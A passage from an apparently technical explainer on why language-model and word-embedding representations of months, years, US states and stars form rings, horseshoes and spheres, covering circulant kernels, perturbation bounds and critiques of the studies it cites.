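The solutions are waves, along with sequences that grow or shrink by a constant factor at each step and matter only near one end or the other. If the kernel's Fourier coefficient falls steadily with frequency, each eigenvalue has only one frequency, so the middle of the eigenvector is a single sinusoid. If two frequencies have the same coefficient, the eigenvector can mix both.

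An older result, Szegő's theorem, describes the sizes of the components. As a Toeplitz table with a fixed kernel grows, its eigenvalues become distributed like the values of the function $\lambda(\theta) = \sum_d C(d)\cos(d\theta)$ at evenly spaced angles. The eigenvalues of a circulant table with the same kernel are exactly such values. If the kernel halves at each step, for instance, the eigenvalues of a long open sequence spread from 1/3 to 3, as they did for the months.

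In *Toeplitz and Circulant Matrices*, Gray (2006) derives the main results for kernels whose absolute values have a finite sum. In *Asymptotics of eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Toeplitz matrices*, Böttcher, Bogoya and colleagues (2017) trace this kind of analysis back more than a century and note that Szegő's theorem has many versions. The classical theorem concerns the eigenvalues as a group, but *On the Asymptotic Equivalence* (2016) shows that for certain types of Toeplitz matrices, each eigenvalue also approaches its circulant counterpart.

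In these theorems, the kernel stays fixed while the sequence grows, so the ends eventually lie many decay lengths apart. In Proposition 3, the kernel instead stretches with the sequence. With $\sigma = 1$, every year is within two decay lengths of every other, and the ends affect the whole curve. Szegő's theorem therefore applies well to a short-range kernel on a long list of words, but not to the horseshoe in the table above.

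### Reading a date off the curve

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, with weights fitted to predict some quantity. Karkada and colleagues wanted to explain why such probes work so well on language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had found that a probe could predict the dates of historical events and the latitude and longitude of places from a model's internal states, even from only a few principal components. This is surprising if each component is a wave, because waves oscillate instead of increasing steadily as dates do.

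A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, however. On the interval from −1 to 1,

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin\pi x - \tfrac12\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac13\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right).$$

These are the waves of a cycle of length 2. The wave with frequency $n$ accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2n^2)$ of the variance of $x$. The first accounts for 61%, so a probe that uses only the first circle of a long cycle leaves 39% unexplained. With five circles, 11% remains. For the 365 calendar dates, the typical error is about 66 days with one circle and 35 days with five. The error falls slowly because the number of the day jumps from 365 back to 1 at New Year, and smooth waves reproduce a jump poorly.

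This calculation depends only on which waves are present, not on the sizes of the circles, because a probe can multiply a small coordinate by a large weight. In a real model, a large weight would also magnify any noise in that coordinate.

Proposition 4 states the result for periodic lattices with any number of dimensions $D$, on the condition that slower waves have larger eigenvalues. For a single cycle with many words, the best probe on the first $r$ components leaves an unexplained share of at most

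$$\varepsilon^2 \le \frac{12}{\pi^2\,(r-1)}.$$

In $D$ dimensions the bound scales as $r^{-1/D}$, so halving it requires about twice as many components for a cycle and four times as many for a map. On a map that wraps round in both directions, the waves can run at any angle, but only those exactly along an axis help predict the coordinate on that axis. Leaving 11% unexplained requires frequencies up to five on each axis. A cycle has 10 components up to that frequency, while the map has 80.

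The test used word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020. For each number of components, Karkada and colleagues ran 100 trials, each time fitting a probe to 60 randomly chosen years and testing it on 60 others. They report that the error on the training years falls at the predicted rate as the number of components grows. Once there are 60 components, the probe can match all 60 training years exactly. The error on the test years peaks sharply at 60 components, but the peak disappears if the fitting penalizes large weights.

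This agreement goes beyond what the proof covers, since years have ends and the proposition assumes a cycle. An open sequence has no jump, so in theory the error should be smaller. With $\sigma = 1$, the first component would leave 5% of the variance unexplained, and the first three would leave 1%. The difference shrinks if co-occurrence falls off quickly. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the first component leaves 25%, which is closer to the 39% for a cycle. A short decay length or noise in the higher components could explain why the rate for cycles also fitted the years.

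### Maps

Places have two coordinates, so the distance in the kernel is the distance on the map. On a regular grid that wraps around, Proposition 1 gives waves in both directions. For grids with edges, Karkada and colleagues calculated the eigenvectors numerically, using an exponential kernel on grids of 4 × 4 and 31 × 31 points. The embedding reproduces the middle of the grid accurately but distorts the edges. Cross-sections of the finer grid have the same horseshoe shape as a sequence of years.

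Real places are also unevenly spaced. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues took the centre of each state and set the entry for two states to

$$M_{ij} = 10\,e^{-d_{ij}/20},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance in degrees of latitude. They chose the 10 and the 20 by eye, and report that other choices would give qualitatively similar results. The 10 can't be a realistic value for $M^*$, whose entries never exceed 2, but it multiplies all eigenvalues equally and so doesn't affect the maps. The distance formula as printed also makes east–west distances about 13% too long, because it applies the factor for the width of a degree of longitude after squaring instead of before.

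The eigenvectors of this table are not exact waves, but the leading ones vary slowly across the country. Karkada and colleagues coloured each state by its value in each eigenvector and compared the maps with those from three kinds of model: their word embeddings from Wikipedia; EmbeddingGemma, a 308-million-parameter model that turns a passage of text into a single vector; and Gemma 2 2B. Both larger models received the phrase "The location of the US state x", with the state's name in place of x.

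The maps agree well by eye in all three cases. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers left out the first component because it separated names that the model processes as two units, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. The tables of inner products for the states also contain patterns unrelated to distance.

This is weaker evidence than the study of months or years. The kernel didn't come from counts, and there is no measurement of how well distance predicts how often two states occur together. Many slowly falling kernels would produce similar smooth maps. The comparison does show that the leading components of all three models follow geography, and that this requires neither a regular grid nor exact sinusoids.

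### The night sky

Seen from Earth, the stars appear to lie on a sphere, and the natural distance between two of them is the angle between their directions. If co-occurrence depends only on this angle, rotating the whole sky leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, just as shifting the calendar leaves the table for months unchanged. Storan and colleagues prove that the embedding then consists of spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines on a sphere.

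The three spherical harmonics of degree 1 are the coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$ of a point on the sphere. To see why these are eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table, suppose we pick a star in direction $p$ and average the directions of all the others, weighting each by its co-occurrence with the first. If stars cover the sky evenly and the weight depends only on the angle between two stars, the components perpendicular to $p$ cancel and the average points along $p$. Multiplying the coordinates by the table therefore only rescales them, and plotting the three components gives back the sphere.

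There are five harmonics of degree 2, such as $xy$ and $x^2-y^2$, and $2\ell+1$ of degree $\ell$. All harmonics of one degree share an eigenvalue. If $C(t)$ is the kernel as a function of the cosine $t$ of the angle, this eigenvalue is

$$c_\ell = \frac12\int_{-1}^{1} C(t)\,P_\ell(t)\,dt,$$

where $P_\ell$ is a Legendre polynomial, with $P_1 = t$ and $P_2 = (3t^2-1)/2$. Take the invented kernel $C(t) = (1+t)^2/2$. It is 2 for a star with itself, 0.5 for stars at right angles and 0 for stars on opposite sides of the sky. The eigenvalues are 1/3 for degree 1, 1/15 for degree 2 and 0 beyond that. Degree 1 then has 75% of the centred variance and degree 2 the remaining 25%.

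Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, had already found a globe of this kind. They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They placed each name in 25 unfinished sentences about what is nearby in the sky, such as "in star atlases X lies close to", and recorded the internal states of seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They predicted each object's position on the celestial sphere from the first few principal components, using a linear regression fitted to the other objects.

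In every model except gpt-oss-120b, this explained up to 65–85% of the variance in position, with median errors as low as 12° to 21°. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°. Yet gpt-oss-120b located over 70% of the objects to within 1° when asked directly for coordinates.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich concluded that the models represent the sky as a sphere, and they tested two alternatives. A flat star chart has an edge where the sky's equivalent of longitude jumps from 360° to 0°, and they found no sign of such a jump in the first eight components. A three-dimensional map would place distant stars farther from the centre, but the radius had no consistent relation to distance, although constellations did lie farther out than stars. They ended by asking how well co-occurrence could explain the result.

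Storan and colleagues reanalysed the published data to answer this question, concentrating on one layer of the 123-billion-parameter model Mistral Large 2. They used the table of inner products between the model's states in place of $M^*$, and gave less weight to objects in crowded parts of the sky. The average entry in each 10° band of separation predicted 49% of the variation in the table, compared with 0.2% when they shuffled the objects.

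The components came in blocks ordered by degree. The first four were mostly of degree 1 and the next four mostly of degree 2, followed by degree 3. The first block has one component too many because the leading component mainly separates stars from constellations. The average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.92 for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2. Shuffling the objects gave 0.12 and 0.17. Five of the seven models had clearly ordered blocks:

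| Model | Variation explained by angle alone ($R^2$) | Fit of sky positions ($R^2$) | Blocks ordered by degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.93 | yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.49 | 0.91 | yes |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.48 | 0.90 | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.87 | yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.90 | yes |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.24 | 0.84 | borderline |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.07 | 0.63 | no |

The fits in this table include every object, so they are higher than the scores from leaving objects out.

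The two accounts are closer than Storan and colleagues suggest. They present their result as a correction, saying that the representation is made of spherical harmonics and is not a sphere. But a regression on the three coordinates of each object can detect only the harmonics of degree 1, which do form a sphere. Adding degree 2 bends this sphere into further dimensions, much as the second wave bends the ring of months into a saddle, but the surface still has one point for each direction in the sky. The reanalysis adds the order and shape of the bends, which the earlier account didn't predict.

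None of this uses word counts, so it can't show that the globe comes from text. To test that, Storan and colleagues took 24 public-domain astronomy books and kept the four in which the entries of $M^*$ correlated significantly with the cosine of the angle between the objects. These books, published between 1866 and 1912, contain 131,000 words and mention 39 of the objects often enough to count. In embeddings built from them, the first three components matched the true sky positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. For degree 2, the figures were 0.39 and 0.27. They attribute the weaker match to the small amount of text, and support this with a simulation.

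The 0.55 is less impressive than it looks because of how they chose the books. A positive correlation between $M^*$ and the cosine of the angle is almost the same as a positive eigenvalue for degree 1, so the selection favoured books that would produce a globe. The other 20 books failed the test, as did text8, the Wikipedia extract used for the months, where the correlation was 0.01. In ordinary text, star names such as Mimosa and Peacock usually refer to something else, so their word embeddings mix different meanings. Language models can use the rest of the sentence to tell the meanings apart, and the globe does depend on the sentence. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich replaced their prompts with general ones, such as "the age of X is estimated to be", the sky positions almost vanished from the first eight components.

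## How noise and broken symmetry distort the rings

No real table of counts is exactly circulant, so the rings in real embeddings are never perfect. We can write the measured table as

$$M^* = \overline{M} + E,$$

where $\overline{M}$ is the circulant table that we get by averaging over all cyclic shifts, and $E$ is the error. The error has four main sources:

- Sampling noise varies at random from entry to entry, because any text contains only a limited number of word pairs.
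- A single odd word, such as "May", disturbs one row and one column.
- A trend or a season makes co-occurrence gradually stronger or weaker across the whole set.
- Uneven spacing breaks the pattern even if the counts follow distance exactly, because the items are not equally far apart.

More text reduces only the first of these.

### Splitting and mixing

Let $c$ and $s$ be the cosine and sine of frequency $k$, scaled to length one. Without an error, both have the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, and any mixture of them is an eigenvector too. An error breaks this tie. To first order, meaning that we ignore terms proportional to the square of the error, the two eigenvalues change by the eigenvalues $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ of the small table

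$$\begin{pmatrix} c^\top E c & c^\top E s\\ c^\top E s & s^\top E s\end{pmatrix}.$$

The circle of radius $\sqrt{2\lambda_k/N}$ then becomes an ellipse with half-widths $\sqrt{2(\lambda_k+\beta_1)/N}$ and $\sqrt{2(\lambda_k+\beta_2)/N}$.

The error also mixes frequencies. If $u_a$ is one axis of the ellipse and the $u_b$ are the waves of all other frequencies, the new eigenvector is approximately

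$$u_a + \sum_b \frac{u_b^\top E\, u_a}{\lambda_a-\lambda_b}\,u_b.$$

The coordinate then becomes a mix of sinusoids, which moves the words off the ellipse. The amplitude of each added sinusoid is inversely proportional to the gap between its eigenvalue and the original sinusoid's.

Small circles are therefore the most easily distorted. In the example where each extra month halves the contribution to the kernel, the eigenvalues for frequencies 1 to 5 are 1.953, 1, 0.6, 0.429 and 0.354. Suppose the error term linking two waves is 0.05. It mixes 5% of the frequency-2 wave into the frequency-1 wave. The mixing rises to 13% between frequencies 2 and 3, 29% between 3 and 4, and 67% between 4 and 5, which is too large for the first-order formula to be reliable. The same change in eigenvalue also has a larger relative effect on a small circle than on a large one.

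The chords in Bach's chorales show this loss of purity. Storan and colleagues calculated the share of each plane's squared length that belongs to the predicted pattern. It is 0.958, 0.873 and 0.662 for the three leading planes, compared with 0.17 for a random plane.

For the months in text8, the first ring has eigenvalues 2.17 and 1.59, which make it 17% longer than it is wide. The second ring has eigenvalues 0.88 and 0.76, which make it only 8% longer than it is wide. The larger ring is more elongated, so the distortion depends on the form of the error as well as its size.

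### One month with half the co-occurrence

Suppose January's entries with the other eleven months in the table are half what the kernel predicts, while its entry with itself is unchanged. Before the change, multiplying January's row by the frequency-1 wave that peaks at January and summing gave 1.953, with 1 from January itself and 0.953 from the other months. Halving the other months' entries removes 0.476. The loss occurs in both January's row and its column, so it is doubled, and scaling the wave to length one divides it by 6. The eigenvalue therefore falls by 2 × 0.476/6 = 0.159, to about 1.79. The other wave of the pair is zero at January, so its eigenvalue stays at 1.953.

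The resulting ellipse has half-widths of 0.571 and 0.547, which is hard to tell from a circle. Mixing has a much more visible effect. January's axis picks up −0.083 of the second-frequency wave, −0.034 of the third and smaller amounts of the rest. All these waves have a crest at January, so their negative contributions add up there and largely cancel elsewhere. To first order, January is now 0.46 from the centre. An exact calculation gives 0.42 and an eigenvalue of 1.81:

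| Month | Position on January's axis before | After |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0.571 | 0.417 |
| February, December | 0.494 | 0.475 |
| March, November | 0.285 | 0.321 |
| April, October | 0 | 0.046 |
| May, September | −0.285 | −0.260 |
| June, August | −0.494 | −0.497 |
| July | −0.571 | −0.586 |

The ring has a dent at January, which lies inside the line between December and February. The other eleven months are all between 0.55 and 0.59 from the centre. January's inner product with itself is still 1, so the squared length missing from the first plane is in planes that the plot doesn't show.

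### Seasons and uneven spacing

A season in the whole set has a different effect. Give the month at angle $\theta$ a strength of $1+\varepsilon\cos\theta$, and multiply each entry of the table by the strengths of both its months. Multiplying a wave of frequency $k$ by $\cos\theta$ produces waves of frequencies $k-1$ and $k+1$. To first order, a once-a-year season therefore mixes neighbouring frequencies but doesn't split the first pair. The amount of the second frequency in the first plane is

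$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2} = 1.55\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the strongest month is 0.66 from the centre and the weakest is 0.48. Adjacent months are about 34° apart near the strongest month and 25° apart near the weakest, so the months of the weak season bunch together.

A seasonal pattern with $m$ cycles a year mixes frequencies that differ by $m$, and it splits the pair of frequency $k$ only if $m = 2k$. A pattern that rises and falls twice a year would therefore split the first pair and leave the second intact. This may be one reason the first ring in text8 is more elongated than the second, though nobody has tested it.

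The uneven spacing of the months is negligible. Their lengths vary from 28 to 31 days, but their midpoints are within about a day of even spacing, or about 1° on the ring. Uneven spacing matters more for places and stars. Adding a word to the set doesn't move the others in a full embedding, because their inner products stay the same, but it does change the centre and the directions of greatest spread.

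If "fall" is added to the four-season example with the same entries as "autumn", the winter–summer eigenvalue stays at 1.3, but the spring–autumn eigenvalue rises to 1.81 because two words now sit at one end of that axis. The original four words still form almost the same square. Unequal eigenvalues can therefore result from words crowding at one point on the ring, even if the ring isn't stretched.

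Giving "autumn" and "fall" a weight of one half each restores the eigenvalue of 1.3. Storan and colleagues used this kind of correction for the night sky. They measured the density of objects around each one, using a bell curve about 20° wide, and weighted each object by the inverse of that density. They applied the weights when centering, computing eigenvectors and estimating the kernel. They describe the crowding as light and expect the analysis would also have worked without weights.

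### How much noise a ring can survive

The first-order formulas apply when the error is small, but two theorems give bounds that also hold for larger errors. Both use the norm of the error, $\lVert E\rVert$, the largest factor by which multiplying by $E$ can lengthen a vector.

Weyl's inequality compares the eigenvalues of the two tables after ranking each set from largest to smallest. No eigenvalue differs from its counterpart by more than $\lVert E\rVert$. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the plane of a pair can tilt. If $g$ is the gap between the pair and the nearest other eigenvalue, one version of the theorem says that the angle of tilt $\phi$ satisfies

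$$\sin\phi \le \frac{\lVert E\rVert}{g-\lVert E\rVert}.$$

For random noise with standard deviation $s$ in each entry, the norm is roughly $2s\sqrt{N}$, or $6.9s$ for twelve months. The gap between the first two circles in the example is 0.953. With $s = 0.05$, the norm is about 0.35 and the first plane can tilt by at most 35°. Once the norm exceeds half the gap, which happens at $s \approx 0.07$, the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the plane. Weyl's inequality then also allows the second circle to overtake the first. The other circles lose their guarantees much earlier:

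| Frequency | Radius | Gap to the nearest other frequency | Noise per entry at which the guarantee ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.953 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.408 | 0.400 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.316 | 0.171 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.267 | 0.074 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.243 | 0.021 | 0.0015 |

These limits are for the worst case, where the error points in the most damaging direction. Random noise spreads over all directions, so its effect is usually smaller. With $s = 0.05$, the mixing formula gives a typical tilt of about 7° for an axis of the first circle, and the two eigenvalues of a pair are typically about $2.5s$, or 0.13, apart.

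A rough calculation for text8 shows how conservative the theorems are. Two month names would co-occur about 17 times by chance. If they co-occur three times as often, the count is about 50, with a random error of about 7. This error changes an entry of 1 in $M^*$ by about 0.1, which exceeds the example's limit of 0.07, yet the ring in text8 is clear. Noise of this size would typically split a pair by about 0.25. The first pair is 0.58 apart, so some of the split is probably a real departure from symmetry, unless the counts fluctuate more than this estimate assumes.

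They may well do so, because month names come in clusters, for example in lists of dates. Storan and colleagues allowed for this with a bootstrap. They cut text8 into 40 consecutive segments of about 425,000 words. Then, 300 times, they drew 40 segments at random with replacement and recalculated the eigenvalues. The spread of the results measures the sampling noise, including the noise from clustering. A lasting difference between months would appear in nearly every draw, so it would not widen the spread.

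In the same text, noise is a greater problem for the 365 dates of the year than for the twelve months. With $N$ words in the cycle, the eigenvalues grow in proportion to $N$ while the norm of the noise grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, so the dates can tolerate about 5.5 times as much noise per entry as the months. But each date is about 30 times rarer than a month, and two dates co-occur about 900 times less often, so the relative error of each count is about 30 times larger.

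### "May"

"May" is unusual among the months because it is also a verb. A static embedding gives each word a single vector, so the two meanings share one row of the table. In text8, probably only about 16% of the occurrences of "may" refer to the month. Suppose the month appears near "June" three times as often as chance predicts, and the verb appears near it exactly as often as chance predicts. The ratio for the combined word is 0.16 × 3 + 0.84 × 1 = 1.32, so its entry with "June" falls from 1 to 0.28. This loss is larger than in the January example, so we expect a deeper dent in the ring.

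Storan and colleagues filtered out most uses of the verb "may", which improved the match with theory. Karkada and colleagues kept the counts unchanged but calculated the principal components from the eleven months other than May. They didn't need to exclude May for the language model, which can use the rest of the sentence to tell the month from the verb.

Leaving out "May" does little to weaken the evidence, because anyone could identify it as the ambiguous month without seeing the plot. The other eleven months can be arranged around a circle in 1.8 million different orders, not counting rotations and reflections, so the correct order is very unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the plot can't support a claim about all twelve months. The filtering experiment is better evidence because it tests the explanation. Removing the verb should have improved the match only if the verb was the problem.

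One can still plot an excluded month on the axes calculated from the others, but its position is hard to interpret. In the twelve-month example, a perfectly regular month plotted this way lands about 0.40 from the centre, while the others are between 0.54 and 0.63 away, because the components fit the months used to calculate them better than any other month. If "May" were excluded and then plotted, part of any dent there would therefore come from the method.

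### Wars, digits and two-part names

The kinks in the curve of years at the two world wars have a similar cause to the dent in the January example, but they affect only a short stretch of a long sequence. A word's coordinate in an eigenvector is the word's matrix row times the eigenvector, divided by the eigenvalue $\lambda$. So if a war raises a year's entries with $m$ nearby years by $h$ each, that year's coordinate changes by a fraction of roughly $hm/\lambda$.

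In the earlier horseshoe example, which covers about 320 years, the first four components have eigenvalues of about 63, 27, 13 and 8. With $h = 0.3$ and six war years, the first component changes by about 3% and the fourth by about 23%. A local disturbance like this hardly changes the overall curve, but it is easy to see in the faster waves.

In the language model Gemma 2 2B, the bright diagonals for years that share their last digit or last two digits are a different kind of irregularity because they preserve translation symmetry. Two years share their last digit exactly when they are a multiple of 10 years apart, and their last two digits when they are a multiple of 100 years apart, so each entry still depends only on the distance between the years. The diagonals add peaks to the kernel at these distances, which strengthen waves with periods such as 10 and 100 years.

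If sharing a last digit adds 0.2 to an entry, the ten-year wave in the horseshoe example has an eigenvalue of about 6.4, so it would come fifth, after the four slow waves. Shared first digits would break the symmetry, because pairs of years the same distance apart can share different numbers of them. For example, 1798 and 1799 share their first three digits, but 1799 and 1800 share only the first.

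For the maps of US states from Gemma 2 2B, Karkada and colleagues left out the component that separates two-word names such as New York. This is more serious than leaving out "May", because the justification comes from looking at the result. It may also have removed some geographic information. Ten of the 48 states have two-word names, and seven of those are on or near the Atlantic coast, so a component that separates these names will also partly separate east from west. A cleaner test would subtract the effect of name length from every state before calculating the components.

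The analysis of the night sky had a similar problem, since the leading component mostly separated stars from constellations. Storan and colleagues looked for the best three-dimensional match to the sky within the first four components. Searching this way would improve the match even for random positions, so they repeated the search with the objects shuffled. The true positions still matched far better. The analysis of the states omitted a component without a similar control.

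### Years that bunch together in the past

Translation symmetry requires that 1720 and 1730 co-occur as strongly, relative to chance, as 1990 and 2000. Several studies suggest that language models treat the two decades differently. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) reports hints that GPT-2 small places the years of the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, with larger distances between more recent years.

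A larger study, by Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked twelve language models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They compared the ratings with a formula in which the distance between two years on the same side of 2025 is

$$\left|\log|2025-i| - \log|2025-j|\right|.$$

By this formula, 2005 and 2015 are 0.69 apart, while 1905 and 1915 are 0.09 apart. For most models, the formula fitted the ratings better than either the difference between the years' logarithms or the number of differing digits. When the prompt said "number" instead of "year", the difference between logarithms fitted best for most models.

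Li and colleagues chose 2025 in advance. They also looked for the point where neighbouring years seemed least alike. In the five models where this point was fairly clear, it fell between 2010 and 2024.

These ratings are answers to a question, so they may not match the geometry of the embeddings. But Li and colleagues also compared the vectors for the same years in three text-embedding models and found that years in the distant past and future formed dense clusters. They suggest that the training text contains fewer distinct events for future years, which would make those years look alike. They didn't count co-occurrences in any text, so this explanation is a conjecture.

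Some of the compression may come from the way models represent quantities in general. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, examined numbers from 1 to 1,000, durations and lengths in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In every layer tested, distances between the models' internal states followed differences in the logarithms of the quantities better than differences in the quantities themselves. For numbers, the logarithm explained 55–63% of the variation in distances, and the number of digits explained 8–15%. The study did not include calendar years. A logarithm of the year itself would compress later four-digit years slightly more than earlier ones, so compression of the past requires a scale that starts from the present.

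A trend of this kind can also be a case of uneven spacing. If co-occurrence depends only on the difference between the logarithms of two years' distances from the present, translation symmetry holds on the logarithmic scale. On that scale, recent years are far apart and older years are close together. The embedding would still be a bent curve, but equal steps along it would cover longer periods further into the past.

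Karkada and colleagues found that one exponential in plain years fits the Wikipedia counts well from 1700 to 2020. That result and the one above can both be right, because the studies differ in the span of years, the models and the quantity measured. The spread of the counts at each distance could also mask a weak trend. Fitting the decay length separately for the eighteenth and twentieth centuries would show whether Wikipedia has such a trend, but nobody appears to have done this.

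### How much text would a clean globe need?

In the four old astronomy books, the match between embeddings and sky positions was only 0.55, compared with 0.92 in the language model Mistral Large 2. Sampling noise is a plausible cause. The books contain 131,000 words and mention each of the 39 objects about 30 times on average, so two such objects would fall within the 30-word window about 0.4 times by chance. With the small constant that Storan and colleagues add to every count, the entry in $M^*$ is −0.49 if the two never co-occur and 1.01 if they co-occur once, so a single sentence can reverse its sign.

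To see whether noise alone could explain the weaker match, Storan and colleagues simulated books of different lengths. They treated the kernel fitted to the real books as exact and used it to compute an expected count for each pair of objects. To vary the length, they multiplied these counts by factors from 1/4 to 128. They then drew random counts from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent chance events. They made 1,000 tables for each factor and scored them the same way as the real one.

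At the books' actual size, 90% of the simulated scores lay between 0.27 and 0.56. The average score rose with the amount of text and reached the language model's 0.92 at about 32 to 64 times the original counts, or 4 to 8 million words. The paper lists no simulated factors between 32 and 128, so the figure of 64 seems to be an interpolation.

The simulation assumes that only angle affects co-occurrence and that every additional book follows the same kernel. It also assumes that pairs occur independently, but a real guide often mentions the same two stars several times in one passage. This clustering increases the noise, so real text would probably need to be longer than in the simulation. The target of 0.92 is also not quite comparable, because it comes from 188 objects and a search within four components, while the simulation uses 39 objects and the first three components.

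The real books also did better than about 93% of the simulated ones. This is surprising, because real text has irregularities besides sampling noise and should score lower than an ideal text of the same length. The likely reason is that Storan and colleagues chose the books in a way that favoured counts that follow the sky. This choice probably also made the fitted kernel too strong, in which case typical astronomy writing would need more than 64 times as much text.

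## Why the ring survives when the month counts are deleted

The derivation of the ring so far uses only the 144 entries of $M^*$ that pair months with each other. Karkada and colleagues tested how much the ring depends on these entries by setting $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$ for every pair of months, including each month with itself, which made all 144 entries zero. They left the other entries, about 625 million, unchanged and embedded all 25,000 words in 1,000 dimensions.

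The months still formed a ring in calendar order, and the inner products between their centred vectors closely resembled the deleted counts. As before, the researchers calculated the principal components without "May".

The edit leaves the months co-occurring as often as chance predicts. In their abstract, Karkada and colleagues give the example of removing all sentences that contain two months, which would be a more drastic change. The months would then never co-occur, so their entries with each other would be −2, and they would also lose their co-occurrences with the other words in those sentences. After the edit to the table, a sentence that mentions January, February and skiing still adds to both months' counts with "skiing".

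### What the small block can't explain

The ring that survives when the twelve-by-twelve block of month counts is erased must come from elsewhere in the table. The simplest reading of the argument attributes the ring entirely to that block, and Storan and colleagues, for example, calculate the embeddings of the months from it alone. Applied to the erased block, their method gives twelve eigenvalues of zero and puts all the months at a single point.

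The proof for the months also required enough dimensions to reproduce every entry of $M^*$. If the inner products still matched the table exactly after the deletion, each month's inner product with itself would be zero, so every month's vector would have length zero and there would be no ring.

The embeddings have only 1,000 dimensions, far too few to match the table exactly. The best fit reproduces patterns that many words share and misses small details, such as the block of zeros for the twelve months. The ring must therefore come from one of the shared patterns.

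### The time of year as a latent variable

Karkada and colleagues propose that this pattern comes from a latent variable, the time of year that a text is about. "Ski" is more common in texts about winter, so it occurs near "December" more often than near "August". "Beach" and "hurricane" occur more often near "August". The order of the months therefore affects many co-occurrence counts besides those between two months.

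In their model, each seasonal word $i$ has a time of year $t_i$ at which it is most common. Its probability in a text about time $t$ is

$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1+g(t-t_i)\big).$$

The function $g$ describes the seasonal swing. It is symmetric, has its peak at zero, falls until half a year away, and averages zero over the year. The model also assumes conditional independence: among texts about the same time of year, the presence of one word has no bearing on the presence of another. The probability of both words at time $t$ is then the product of their separate probabilities. Averaging over a year of length $T$ gives

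$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\,\frac1T\int_{-T/2}^{T/2} \big(1+g(t-t_i)\big)\big(1+g(t-t_j)\big)\,dt.$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. The 1 stays, and the two terms with a single $g$ vanish because $g$ averages zero. The last term depends only on the gap between $t_i$ and $t_j$:

$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\,\big(1+\tilde K(t_i-t_j)\big),\qquad \tilde K(\Delta)=\frac1T\int_{-T/2}^{T/2} g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)\,du.$$

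$\tilde K$ is the autocorrelation of $g$, which measures how well the seasonal curve matches a copy of itself shifted by $\Delta$. The entry of $M^*$ is $\tilde K/(1+\tilde K/2)$, so it also depends only on $\Delta$. Translation symmetry, until now an assumption, follows from this model and holds for all seasonal words, not only the months.

The kernel also falls with distance, as the calendar ring requires. Like the kernels in the earlier proof, $g$ is a constant plus a sum of arcs, and the overlap between two arcs never grows as they move apart.

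The simplest example is $g(t) = a\cos(2\pi t/T)$, with $a$ at most 1 so that no probability is negative. The product of two cosines is half the cosine of their difference plus half the cosine of their sum. The second part averages to zero over the year, which leaves

$$\tilde K(\Delta) = \frac{a^2}{2}\cos\frac{2\pi\Delta}{T}.$$

With $a = 0.8$, a word is nine times as common at its peak as at its low point. Two words with the same peak co-occur 1.32 times as often as chance predicts, and two words with peaks half a year apart co-occur 0.68 times as often.

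This kernel contains only the once-a-year wave, so to leading order the words lie on a single circle, without the saddle. Converting $\tilde K$ to $M^*$ adds a twice-a-year wave, as in the earlier seasonal example, but for $a = 0.8$ it is less than a tenth as strong as the main wave.

The months in text8 have a much larger second circle, with an eigenvalue 0.44 times that of the first. Each eigenvalue is proportional to the square of the amplitude of the corresponding wave in $g$. If the season alone produced these counts, the twice-a-year wave would need about two-thirds the amplitude of the once-a-year wave. The use of a month's name would then peak more sharply than a cosine, which seems plausible.

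### How other words place the months

Two seasonal words are enough to show how the ring can form without any month–month counts. Suppose that "ski" peaks in January and "blossom" in April, with $a = 0.8$. To leading order, the months have these entries with the two words:

| Month | Entry with "ski" | Entry with "blossom" |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0.32 | 0 |
| February | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| April | 0 | 0.32 |
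| July | −0.32 | 0 |
| October | 0 | −0.32 |

Plotting one column against the other puts the months on a circle in calendar order. An embedding does much the same with many more words. After the deletion, January's row has entries only for non-month words, so its position is a weighted sum of those words' positions.

### Why 144 entries make so little difference

For $N$ seasonal words with peaks spread evenly over the year, the whole table is circulant. Each eigenvalue is a sum over all $N$ words, so the eigenvalues and the gaps between those of different frequencies grow in proportion to $N$. With the cosine, the leading eigenvalue is $Na^2/4$. For $a = 0.8$, this is 160 for 1,000 words and 1,600 for 10,000.

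The deletion changes the same 144 entries of $M^*$ however large the vocabulary is. No entry exceeds 2 in absolute value, so the norm of the change is at most 24. Karkada and colleagues conclude from the theorems of Weyl and Davis–Kahan that, for a fixed number of dimensions, the effect on the leading eigenvectors disappears as $N$ grows.

That leaves a possible gap in the argument. Twelve months make up only a tiny part of an eigenvector with thousands of entries, so a small change to the whole could still be a large change for them. The cosine kernel has an exact solution that settles this point. Let $c = a^2/2$, and add $n$ other seasonal words, spread evenly over the year, to the twelve months. After the deletion, the leading pair has the eigenvalue

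$$\lambda = \frac{c}{4}\left(n+\sqrt{n^2+48n}\right).$$

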